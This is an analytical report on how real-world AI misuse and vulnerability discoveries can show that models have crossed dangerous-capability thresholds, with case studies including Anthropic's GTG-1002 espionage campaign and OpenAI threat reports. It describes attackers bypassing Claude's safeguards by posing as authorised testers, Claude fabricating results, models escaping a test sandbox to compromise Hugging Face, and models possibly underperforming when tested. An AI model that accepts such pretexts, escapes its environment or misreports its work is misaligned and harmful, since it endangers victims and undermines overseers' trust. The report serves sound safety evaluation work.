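# Real-world misuse and discoveries as evidence of dangerous AI capability

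## Capability thresholds and the evidence that one has been crossed

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks. In them, each company names the abilities it would regard as dangerous and commits to testing new models for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), backed by more than 30 countries, describes these frameworks as typically consisting of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, the company will strengthen its safeguards, for example by guarding the model more tightly against theft or blocking certain user requests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a count by the evaluation organisation METR, which found such thresholds in nine of twelve published policies. The main companies track the same three risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons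 and the automation of AI research.

Evidence that a model has reached a threshold can come from the laboratory or from the field. In the laboratory, companies and outside evaluators test models with exam questions, hacking puzzles or break-ins on a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks). Field evidence comes from real systems, real software or real attacks. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their closed environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, treats the episode as an early case of dangerous ability and loss of control compounding each other.

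### Abilities, agents and software flaws

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could enable severe harm if someone misused it or the system acted on it. CSIS reserves the term for a skill that materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. Most such paths have several constraints. A model may explain uranium enrichment well, for example, but its user would still need centrifuges. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because the same model can look harmless or formidable depending on the software around it.

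Most of the events at issue involve agents. An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. A language model only produces text, so another program has to turn that text into commands, run them and feed the results back. Reid and colleagues call the program that runs the loop the harness, and the additions that supply tools and memory the scaffold. The distinction makes little difference for weighing evidence, so "harness" here means all the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions.

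A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to make a system do what its owner forbids. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so has had zero days to fix. The glossary entry *zero day attack* from NIST, the US standards agency, also covers flaws in hardware and firmware. Zero-days matter especially as evidence of capability because a model is very unlikely to have copied from its training data a flaw that nobody had yet described.

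### Ruling out and ruling in

A rule-out evaluation is a test that a model can fail, and failing it supports the claim that the model is below a capability threshold. Rule-in evidence supports the claim that a model has reached or passed a threshold. Ruling a capability out and ruling it in differ in difficulty, for reasons that are partly logical and partly statistical.

One genuine success proves that a model has an ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a success sets a lower bound on a model's abilities, but no test can set an upper bound. A success shows less than it appears to if the answer had leaked into the training data, the scoring program was faulty, or a person did the hard part. A single success also does not show how often the model can repeat it. A model that finds a serious flaw once in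 a thousand tries has the ability, but may be of little use to anyone who cannot run it a thousand times.

Failures give something weaker, a limit on the success rate. Suppose a model fails at a task in n independent tries, and let p be its true chance of success on each. An unbroken run of failures then has probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper bound on p at the usual 95% confidence level:

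p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For n = 100, the exact bound is 2.95% and the shortcut gives 3%. Medical researchers have used this "rule of three" for decades. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it to authors tempted to call a drug safe because no serious side effect appeared, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

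A hundred straight failures are compatible with a success rate of 2.95%, and at that rate an attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next hundred tries. To show that successes are rare enough that a determined user would give up, an evaluator may need far more tries than anyone runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works this out for public test suites that count harmful answers. If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, the upper bound on the harm rate is about one in 174. If the true rate were one in a thousand, a suite of that size would produce no harmful answers 59% of the time. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) applies formal tests to published results and concludes that several widely cited negative findings were too small to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

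The bound also assumes independent tries, and real tests often break that assumption. If an expert sends a model a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, they count as one try. Evaluators also tend to write prompts in families of near-copies, and a model that fails one will probably fail the others. For families of ten prompts with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, Kaur divides the number of tries by 1.9. A hundred tries then carry roughly as much information as 53 independent ones, and the bound rises from 3% to about 6%.

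The attempt record, a full list of tries including failures, matters because a success rate can be computed from it. Kaur gives an example of how easily part of this record can go unreported. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had drawn a response worse than a standard refusal from its Claude 2 model. The company had sampled five responses to every prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is the one users experience.

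Even a long run of independent failures is evidence only about what a model can do with the harness and effort used in those tests. The standard example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a test that includes exploiting a common type of memory flaw. At first the model succeeded on 5% of those tasks. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better harness, and, according to Barnett and Thiergart, it solved 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A narrow and correct confidence interval around the original 5% would have applied only to the model's performance with the old harness.

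A failure to elicit an ability can be strong evidence that a model lacks it, provided that failure would have been improbable if the model had the ability. A skilled team can make it improbable. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, as Kaur does for illustration, that campaigns by a red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) draw the ability out of nine in ten capable models and produce a false hit on one in ten incapable models. The probability that one campaign finds nothing is then 0.1 if the model is capable and 0.9 if it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1 to 9 for the claim that the model is capable. One campaign of that quality provides as much information as thousands of passive prompts on a rare harm.

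The team must first try its method on a model known to have the ability, though, to learn how often the method finds an ability that is present. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the hit rate they obtained. Even a published rate would overstate how well the method works if the model under test detects that it is being tested and underperforms.

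The asymmetry also depends on the claim. It is strongest when the question is whether a model can do something at all, under any harness. When the question is how often the model does it, the asymmetry may disappear or reverse. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or to 0.5%, and finds that 520 prompts with no harmful answers are stronger evidence for the lower rate than a single harmful answer is for either. Capability thresholds mostly concern whether a model can do something, so one good field report can outweigh many null results.

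### When every model passes

Rule-out evaluations test for skills that a model would need in order to be dangerous. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) quotes Anthropic's argument that a model without the skills tested by a set of hacking puzzles could hardly run an attack alone or give experts meaningful help. A model that failed the puzzles was therefore below the level of concern, but passing them did not show that a model had reached that level, because an attack may also require other skills.

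Such a test can lose its value quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 99% of models above a threshold pass the test and that, when it was new, 20% of models below the threshold also passed. A model below the threshold was then 80 times as likely to fail as one above it (80% against 1%), and a model above was about five times as likely to pass as one below. A year or two later, the models below the threshold have improved, and 95% of them pass. The likelihood ratio of a pass has dropped to 0.99/0.95, or 1.04, so a company that reports another pass gives readers almost no evidence about which side of the threshold its model is on.

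A test is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Saturated hacking tests are now common, and biology tests also began to saturate early. Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic declared LAB-Bench, a biology test, saturated for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and no longer a valid way to rule out a threshold, then reported the next generation's score as below the threshold without repeating that caveat. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biological tests and was close to saturating the fourth. OpenAI still placed the model just below its high-risk level and, according to Stein-Perlman, did not explain what result would have changed that decision.

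When objective tests can no longer settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, developers rely on judgement. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report that accompanies the model), Anthropic acknowledged that the model saturated many of the company's most concrete, objectively scored evaluations. It relied instead on trends in performance, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and on reports from its own staff, which it called subjective. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's verdict on automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Since version 3 of its framework took effect in February 2026, Anthropic has also said less about "rule-in" and "rule-out" tests, although it must still address whether a model has crossed a threshold.

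*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) reproduces the problem in a mathematical model of testing, where evaluators estimate a lower bound on a system's ability from the dangers their tests detect. In one scenario, the tests thin out above a certain level, and the chance of detecting a danger falls to one in ten. As real ability grows past that level, the estimate falls further and further behind. Some of the lost information may be recoverable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) finds that transcripts of correctly solved questions still hold signs of how able a model is, even when the scores are indistinguishable. These signs help to rank models but don't show whether the best of them could break into a defended company.

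### What a field report has to establish

An intrusion or a newly found flaw can fill part of this gap, because the difficulty is real and no one chose the task for being easy to score. But a report of such an event shows that a threshold has been crossed only if five conditions hold: the event happened, AI took part, AI did the step that matters, that step meets the threshold's wording, and someone can tie the result to a particular model or at least to the AI available at the time.

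Each condition presupposes the earlier ones, so its probability should be conditional on them. The probability that all the conditions hold is the product of these conditional probabilities. The table gives invented values for the first four.

| Condition | How it can fail | Probability if the earlier conditions hold (illustration) | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happened | Investigators misread the logs, or someone exaggerated | 0.95 | 0.95 |
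| AI took part | The signs of AI use have another explanation | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| AI did the step that matters | A person or an ordinary hacking tool did it | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| The step meets the threshold's wording | The threshold requires a harder target, a less skilled user or less human help | 0.50 | 0.36 |

A reader who is 95% sure that the event took place and 95% sure that AI was involved should still put the chance that the report shows the threshold was crossed at only 0.36. Better forensics on the first condition would barely help, because complete certainty that the event took place would raise that chance only to 0.38. Raising the probability of the last condition from 0.5 to 0.9 would instead raise it to 0.65.

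The third condition can be in doubt when it is unclear what happened during the attack. If an attacker used an AI to draft emails or tidy up code during an intrusion, the AI took part, but a person may still have found the way in. Detailed logs can often settle this, if they survive and their owner shares them.

Two people can agree on every fact in a report and still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold if the threshold's wording is unclear, and logs can't resolve that disagreement. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that company thresholds often don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert, or whether the claim is about the model alone or the model in a given setting. One of Anthropic's biological thresholds refers to significant help for certain groups seeking new weapons. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos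 Preview and many other models already give such help simply by making people more productive. It rejected that reading as far from the risk it had in mind and said it would probably revise the text.

The table omits the fifth condition, attribution to a model, because its importance depends on who is asking. Attribution can also mean judging who ran an attack, but here it means judging which AI model did the work. A company deciding on safeguards for its own model must know that its model did the work. If it were only 70% sure (again an invented figure), the combined figure would fall from 0.36 to 0.25. A government that wants to know what attackers can now do may need only the date of the attack, since some model available by then evidently had the ability. When the events take place inside a company's own test, as in the Hugging Face case, the company knows which models it was running,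 so it can establish this condition with almost no extra work.

The 0.36 is the chance that one report is enough to show that a model has crossed the threshold. The chance that some model has crossed it may be much higher, because a model can have an ability that this event did not reveal.

### Could the actor have done it without AI?

Uplift is how much better someone does with AI than the same person would do without it. All five conditions can hold while uplift is close to zero. For example, a team of expert hackers may hand a whole operation to an agent just to save time. The operation is then evidence of what the agent can do, but not that the team needed it.

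CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate at a certain height. Each actor already has part of a ladder, built from money, expertise, equipment and access, and AI adds rungs. The same added rungs may get a well-equipped group through the gate but leave a novice far below it, so a statement about uplift has to specify the actor. Because the victim's logs may look alike in both cases, it also matters whether investigators can attribute the attack to a person or group. If they can't, they can only guess at the attackers' skill.

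Laboratories can measure uplift directly by giving one group of people the AI and another group only ordinary tools. A field report has no such comparison, because nobody observes the same criminals attempting the same break-in without their AI agent. But a small controlled study that finds no significant difference has not shown that there is none. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that researchers instead test whether the effect lies within a range they declared acceptable beforehand. It also recommends studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

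Any claim about uplift also needs to state its baseline. Anthropic measures biological uplift against the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker, while many other frameworks compare a new model with AI already on the market. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that comparing with AI already on the market can let danger grow in steps that are each minor relative to the last. Whether uplift belongs in the chain depends on the threshold. If the threshold refers to helping a novice, the fourth condition cannot hold until uplift has been assessed. A threshold about what an agent can do unaided can be crossed even if others could have done the same.

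### Weighing a report against what was known before

The chain takes a single report apart. To combine a report with earlier knowledge, the tool is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose that before seeing any report, an analyst gives odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% probability, that current AI has a certain ability. A report then arrives that is 25 times more probable if the ability exists than if it does not. The odds become 25 to 4, or a probability of about 86%. These figures are illustrative. Kaur shows that a reproduced finding from a procedure with a false-positive probability of ε has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, so a ratio of 25 corresponds to a procedure that would produce such a finding by mistake 4% of the time.

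The result depends heavily on both the likelihood ratio and the starting odds. If the report would appear 20% of the time even when the claim is false, the ratio is 5 and the analyst ends at 56%. If the starting odds were 1 to 99, even the stronger report would lead only to 20%. The doubts in the chain lower the likelihood ratio. The attacker may have boasted, or a human may have done the difficult part, and the more such explanations there are, the more probable the report is when the claim is false and the less it should change the analyst's estimate. A report that criminals used a chatbot to write better emails would be about equally probable whether or not AI could run an attack alone, so its likelihood ratio for that claim is near 1, however well documented it is.

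The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. Kaur derives a rule for release from how bad it is to release an unsafe model compared with delaying release unnecessarily. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad, release is justified only when the odds of danger are at or below 1 to 100. The analyst's starting odds were 1 to 4, far above that limit. On those assumptions, the company should have strengthened its safeguards before any report arrived, and the report mainly affects what anyone can assert in public.

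### Two reports from the same data

If a second report arrives, also with a ratio of 25, we can multiply again to get odds of 625 to 4, or 99.4%, only if the second report is independent of the first, given the truth or falsehood of the claim. In general, the second factor must be the probability of the second report given that the claim is true *and* the first report arrived, divided by its probability given that the claim is false and the first report arrived.

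Suppose the second report only restates the first, as when a newspaper summarises a company's disclosure or a consultancy includes the same incident in its annual review. The second report is then equally likely to appear whether the original finding was right or wrong, so the factor is 1 and the odds stay at 25 to 4. Kaur makes a related point about test results, that relabelling or aggregating the same raw data cannot increase the evidence in it. Reports are also repeated in the literature on testing. Barnett and Thiergart describe the rise from 5% to 100% on Meta's hacking test, and so does Stein-Perlman, but both accounts refer to the same experiment.

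Many reports are only partly independent of earlier ones. A second team that analyses the original logs may catch an error in the first team's reasoning, but it cannot catch one in the logs. Its agreement might multiply the odds by, say, 3, from 25:4 to 75:4, or a probability of about 95%. A new incident with different victims and investigators could multiply the odds by the full 25.

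## Misuse reports published by AI companies

An organisation that finds intruders in its network can usually work out some of what they did, but often cannot tell whether a person, a script or an AI model chose the commands. The company that runs the model has records showing that the model took part, but it cannot see the victim's network. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published reports based on such records.

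### What a provider can see

A provider, a company that runs a model for customers, receives every prompt, generates every output and knows which account sent each request. If the customer is running an agent, the provider also sees its tool calls, such as a request to scan an address or open a file, and the results the harness returns. During an attack, the provider may therefore see a list of the victim's servers, or the stolen files if the attacker has the model sort them.

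Single requests are often ambiguous, because companies also scan networks and try passwords to test their own defences. OpenAI (2025) describes looking for patterns in an actor's behaviour rather than judging interactions in isolation. The account behind a request can also be misleading. Several groups in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) used API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers to run attacks. An API key lets a program use a model at the key holder's expense, so the attacks looked like the customers' own work. One politically motivated hacker worked this way for a month.

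A provider knows much less about what happens on other companies' computers. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said that when attackers use several models, each provider gets "just a glimpse", according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may switch models between stages of an operation. If they download a model and run it on their own machines, no provider sees how they use it.

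The effect on the victim is also hard to observe. The provider has the agent's report of a break-in, which may be false, and needs victims or other investigators to check it. Outside investigators can also help connect a user account to a known group. OpenAI (2025) linked one cluster of accounts to hackers whom the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. In at least one case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

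### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation by a group it labelled GTG-1002 and judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic says it validated "a handful" of successful intrusions. Over ten days it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

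The attackers had built a harness around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The harness split each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to separate instances of Claude, tracked progress and used the results in later requests. Claude reached its tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software. Most of these tools were open-source programs, such as network scanners and password crackers, that security professionals use in authorised tests. The code the attackers wrote themselves was mainly for connecting these tools.

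Anthropic divides the operation into six phases.

| Phase | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Entered a target and posed as a security firm doing defensive tests, to get past Claude's safety training |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped systems and looked for weak points, on several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding and testing flaws | Found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and tested that code | Reviewed the findings and approved the exploitation |
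| Spreading through the network | Collected passwords and certificates and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed them and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Documentation | Kept records from which the work could resume | Apparently handed lasting access to other teams |

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw in a target's server, writing an exploit and, once it had approval, using it to get in. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In a second example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, creating a hidden account for later access and summarising what it had found, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

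Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work across the whole campaign. In a shorter post under the same title, the company says humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. At its peak, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second. The post originally gave the rate as thousands per second, but Anthropic corrected it the next day.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. Some of the credentials it reported did not work, and some of the discoveries it called important were public information. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

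### What the campaign rules in

The first condition in the chain is that the event happened. Anthropic's traffic is good evidence that someone attempted the attacks, but weaker evidence that the attacks succeeded, because the model invented some of the successes it reported to the operators. Anthropic does not explain how it validated the handful of successes it counts, but counting only a handful among 30 targets suggests that it did not take the model's reports at face value.

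AI was clearly involved, and the provider is in the best position to confirm this. It is almost as certain which model was used, although the report names only the product, Claude Code, and not the model version.

Which step the AI must have done depends on the claim. If the claim is that an agent can carry an intrusion from the first scan to the theft of data, the decisive step is choosing what to try next in an unfamiliar network, and Anthropic says Claude did this. It argues that the pace of requests proves the model was working autonomously. The pace rules out a person typing each command, but not an ordinary script, which can also send several requests a second. The content of the work is stronger evidence, because writing an exploit to fit a particular server, or judging which stolen files an intelligence service would want, is hard to script in advance.

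The human approvals do not necessarily show that Claude needed help, since the operator may have been cautious and Claude might have succeeded without pausing. The human checks on Claude's results are stronger evidence that it did, because someone had to catch the invented credentials before the next step relied on them. A record of each attempt would show how far Claude got when nobody intervened, but Anthropic did not publish one.

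The case is therefore strong evidence that by September 2025 a commercial model in a harness built by skilled people could automate known hacking techniques against many real targets at once, and sometimes succeed. The claim was plausible beforehand, so it didn't need overwhelming proof. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that researchers at New York University had already used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

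The case is much weaker evidence that AI could discover new kinds of weakness or find zero-days. Anthropic writes that Claude discovered vulnerabilities, but it means weaknesses in the systems under attack. Its example is a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider trick a server into sending requests for them. Security professionals have long known about this type of flaw, and Anthropic does not state whether anyone had already reported this instance. Anthropic also stresses that the group relied little on advanced exploit development.

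Later analysis supports the same reading. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, described the campaign as a list of entries from that catalogue. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Anthropic's own investigators (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), counted 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk actors they had studied used a similar number. In their view, the group stood out because it had an agent chain the techniques together. The report on this campaign would be very weak evidence that a model had crossed a capability threshold for finding zero-days.

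The case also does not show that AI lets novices carry out such attacks. The operators were well resourced, and Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the harness was the hardest part and took intensive human work. Klein thought the operation would have needed about ten people without AI. If that is right, AI saved a capable group a lot of labour. Anthropic also said that less experienced groups can "potentially" do the same, but that is a forecast.

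### The critics and the replies

Security researchers first objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or traces left by their tools. Reports on intrusions usually include these so that other organisations can check whether the same people have attacked them. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, contrasts this omission with a recent warning about Chinese espionage from the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners, which gave detailed indicators. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them.

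Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements. That helps the defenders who received them, but outsiders still can't check the report. Beaumont is correct that the attackers used off-the-shelf techniques, as Anthropic had also said. This limits what the case shows about new attack methods, but it doesn't contradict the claim that an agent carried out existing ones.

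Nobody outside Anthropic has publicly confirmed its central findings. Every technique listed in MITRE's entry cites Anthropic's report, so the entry adds almost no independent evidence. MITRE also words the attribution a little more cautiously, describing the group as having a "likely China nexus".

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said readers could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done, how often people had to step in, or how reliable the outputs were. The report covers some of this in general terms, but it doesn't give enough detail to calculate a success rate or to compare the harness with a conventional script running the same tools.

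Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% for the AI share of the work is reasonable as a rough description of who did the routine work, but it can't serve as a measurement of autonomy. Anthropic says it based the figure on the tempo of operations, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but gives no formula. It applies the figure to "tactical work" in one place and to "the campaign" in another. Measured by time, the AI share in the two worked examples ranges from 86 to 99%. The share also depends on which human work is counted. In a hypothetical case where Claude worked ten hours on each of 30 targets and people worked half an hour on each, the AI share would be 95%. If people had also spent 200 hours building the harness, it would fall to 58%. If we counted only the critical decisions, it would be zero, since people made all of them.

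Murray also finds the claims unsurprising, because many hacking tasks resemble the programming that Claude Code does every day. That makes the report easier to believe. Murray's other point is a reason for doubt. AI agents often fail at difficult tasks, so the attackers would have needed unusually dependable performance. But Anthropic describes undependable performance, with fabricated results and few successful intrusions, and Murray suggests that the fabrication may explain why so few intrusions succeeded.

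Other critics pointed to Anthropic's interests. The Stack quotes a security consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". It also reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US senator alarmed by the case that people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped in their own favour, were manipulating him. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta competes with Anthropic. Anthropic gains from a reputation for powerful models and vigilant staff, but it also had to admit that its product had helped break into companies and government agencies after a simple deception, and it volunteered the evidence of Claude's mistakes. Its interests are a better reason to discount phrases such as "fundamental shift" than to doubt that the operation took place.

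The identity of the attackers is less certain than Claude's involvement. As evidence of Chinese state involvement, Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state hackers, targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security, and activity that mostly took place during office hours and stopped at weekends and on a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would use an American model whose maker was likely to notice, and wondered whether the group wanted to be seen. If Anthropic misidentified the group, the case still shows what Claude could do, but estimates of how much the attackers needed Claude would have to change.

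### From one extortionist to many groups

Three months before the GTG-1002 report, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a lone criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort money. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions that falsely presented the work as authorised security testing. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped break into networks and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It then analysed the victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

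Anthropic illustrated the case with simulated instructions and ransom notes, so readers could not examine the originals. Its judgement of the agent's autonomy also changed. In August it wrote that Claude had made both tactical and strategic decisions. In November, to show what was new about GTG-1002, it wrote that humans were still very much directing the earlier operation. Both descriptions may be true, but they show that the company had no fixed scale of autonomy for comparing the two cases.

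The September 2026 report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic writes that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by publicly available harnesses for offensive agents. The 2025 finding that building the harness was the hard part therefore applies less to later attackers, who could download one.

In the most autonomous cases, groups of AI agents worked on several victims in parallel for hours or days. One operator linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, breached a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The operator also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says agents did nearly all the work. A Russian espionage group had agents test its malware against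 security products and, if it was detected, rebuild it until it no longer was.

People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins in the report, a person directed every step. An increase in autonomy is therefore evidence about the cost and speed of attacks, but it doesn't measure the harm they do.

The biggest change in rule-in evidence is that people have used AI to find or exploit previously unknown software flaws. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, set up what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry. AI agents took apart the software of security products, guessed where flaws might lie, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on laboratory copies, revising it until something worked. The group found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in one major security product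 and confirmed them in its own laboratory. A related workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in how WordPress, a popular program for running websites, handles reinstallation. The exploit worked on at least four victims' sites.

The WordPress case is the stronger of the two because the exploit gave the attacker an administrator's account on real websites. In the other case, Anthropic does not name the security product, so neither its maker nor outside researchers can check the finding from the public report, and the "possible" zero-days may turn out to be false alarms. The report also states that no operation depended on an entirely novel technique, which is compatible with new flaws because a new flaw can belong to a familiar type. Together, the cases show that AI helped people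 find and exploit new flaws, which GTG-1002 did not show. They don't show how much of the search the models could have done without people who knew where to look.

Anthropic goes further and concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Its best example is the hacktivist, who, working alone, tracked 42 targets, got inside at least 14 of them, and built a search engine containing tens of millions of stolen personal records. But the members of the exploit foundry were hardly novices. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparison group.

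The newer report includes indicators of compromise for several groups, which addresses one complaint about its predecessor. Microsoft had independently described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that the Russian group used to steal data and plant malware. This corroborates the attack method, though Anthropic doesn't cite Microsoft as evidence of AI's role. The newer report is also clearer about which models were used. The attackers used versions of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. The cases therefore show the minimum that the less capable models can do, but don't show what the strongest ones can do.

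Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable and new, not because they were typical. Guru and colleagues describe a broader set, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Live intrusions run by agents were therefore a small part of even the misuse that Anthropic could describe in detail.

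The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and they used Anthropic's own risk score, which combines the actor's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The rise is reasonable evidence that more dangerous uses were reaching the company's attention, but it doesn't measure how fast the models' hacking ability grew.

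### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI began public threat reporting in February 2024 and had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Only some involved hacking, and in those cases the uses of AI were weaker than the ones Anthropic reported. In OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025), people linked to two Chinese hacking groups used ChatGPT for vulnerability research, scripting, translation and troubleshooting. In OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025), a Russian-speaking programmer used ChatGPT to debug and refine Windows malware. In October 2025, OpenAI described Russian-speaking criminals who sought help with password-stealing programs, and Korean-speaking operators who sought help with malware and the systems that control it.

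In all these cases the model acted as a programming assistant, and OpenAI does not describe it running an intrusion. IT Brew (2025) reported that the company also saw no evidence that its models were giving attackers novel offensive capabilities. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, which used familiar techniques. The two companies' reports differ in how much of the work the model did, and the dates don't explain this, because OpenAI published its cases in the same year as Anthropic's account. The product may explain it. Among the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 80% had misused Claude Code, which can run commands itself, whereas OpenAI's cases concern ChatGPT accounts.

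OpenAI's 2026 reports contain little comparable to Anthropic's newer cases. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, cover scams and influence operations, and its June and October threat reports also cover influence operations. OpenAI published hacking cases in 2025 when it had them, so the lack of new ones is evidence that it found nothing as striking as the exploit foundry. The evidence is slight because attackers may have preferred other models, escaped detection or appeared in cases that OpenAI chose not to publish.

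## Attack records recovered by security investigators

A provider can see little of an attack beyond what its own model did. Security firms work from what attackers leave behind: exploit code, traces on victims' machines and, repeatedly in 2026, servers left open to anyone on the internet. This material can reveal the use of any model, including one that attackers run themselves and no provider monitors. Its value varies a lot. The third condition in the chain, that AI did the step that matters, is easy to check in some kinds of record and nearly impossible in others.

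| Source, from most to least informative | What investigators can recover | What usually stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's server, with the agent's session logs | The operator's instructions, the agent's steps and its failures | Work done on other machines or in deleted logs |
| A decoy server that an agent contacts | Fragments of the agent's working memory | The rest of the campaign |
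| A victim's system | Commands, their timing and their effects | Whether a person, a script or a model chose each command |
| Exploit or malware code | Signs that AI wrote it, and sometimes a built-in prompt | Who found the flaw, and whether the attack worked |

### What exploit code shows about its author

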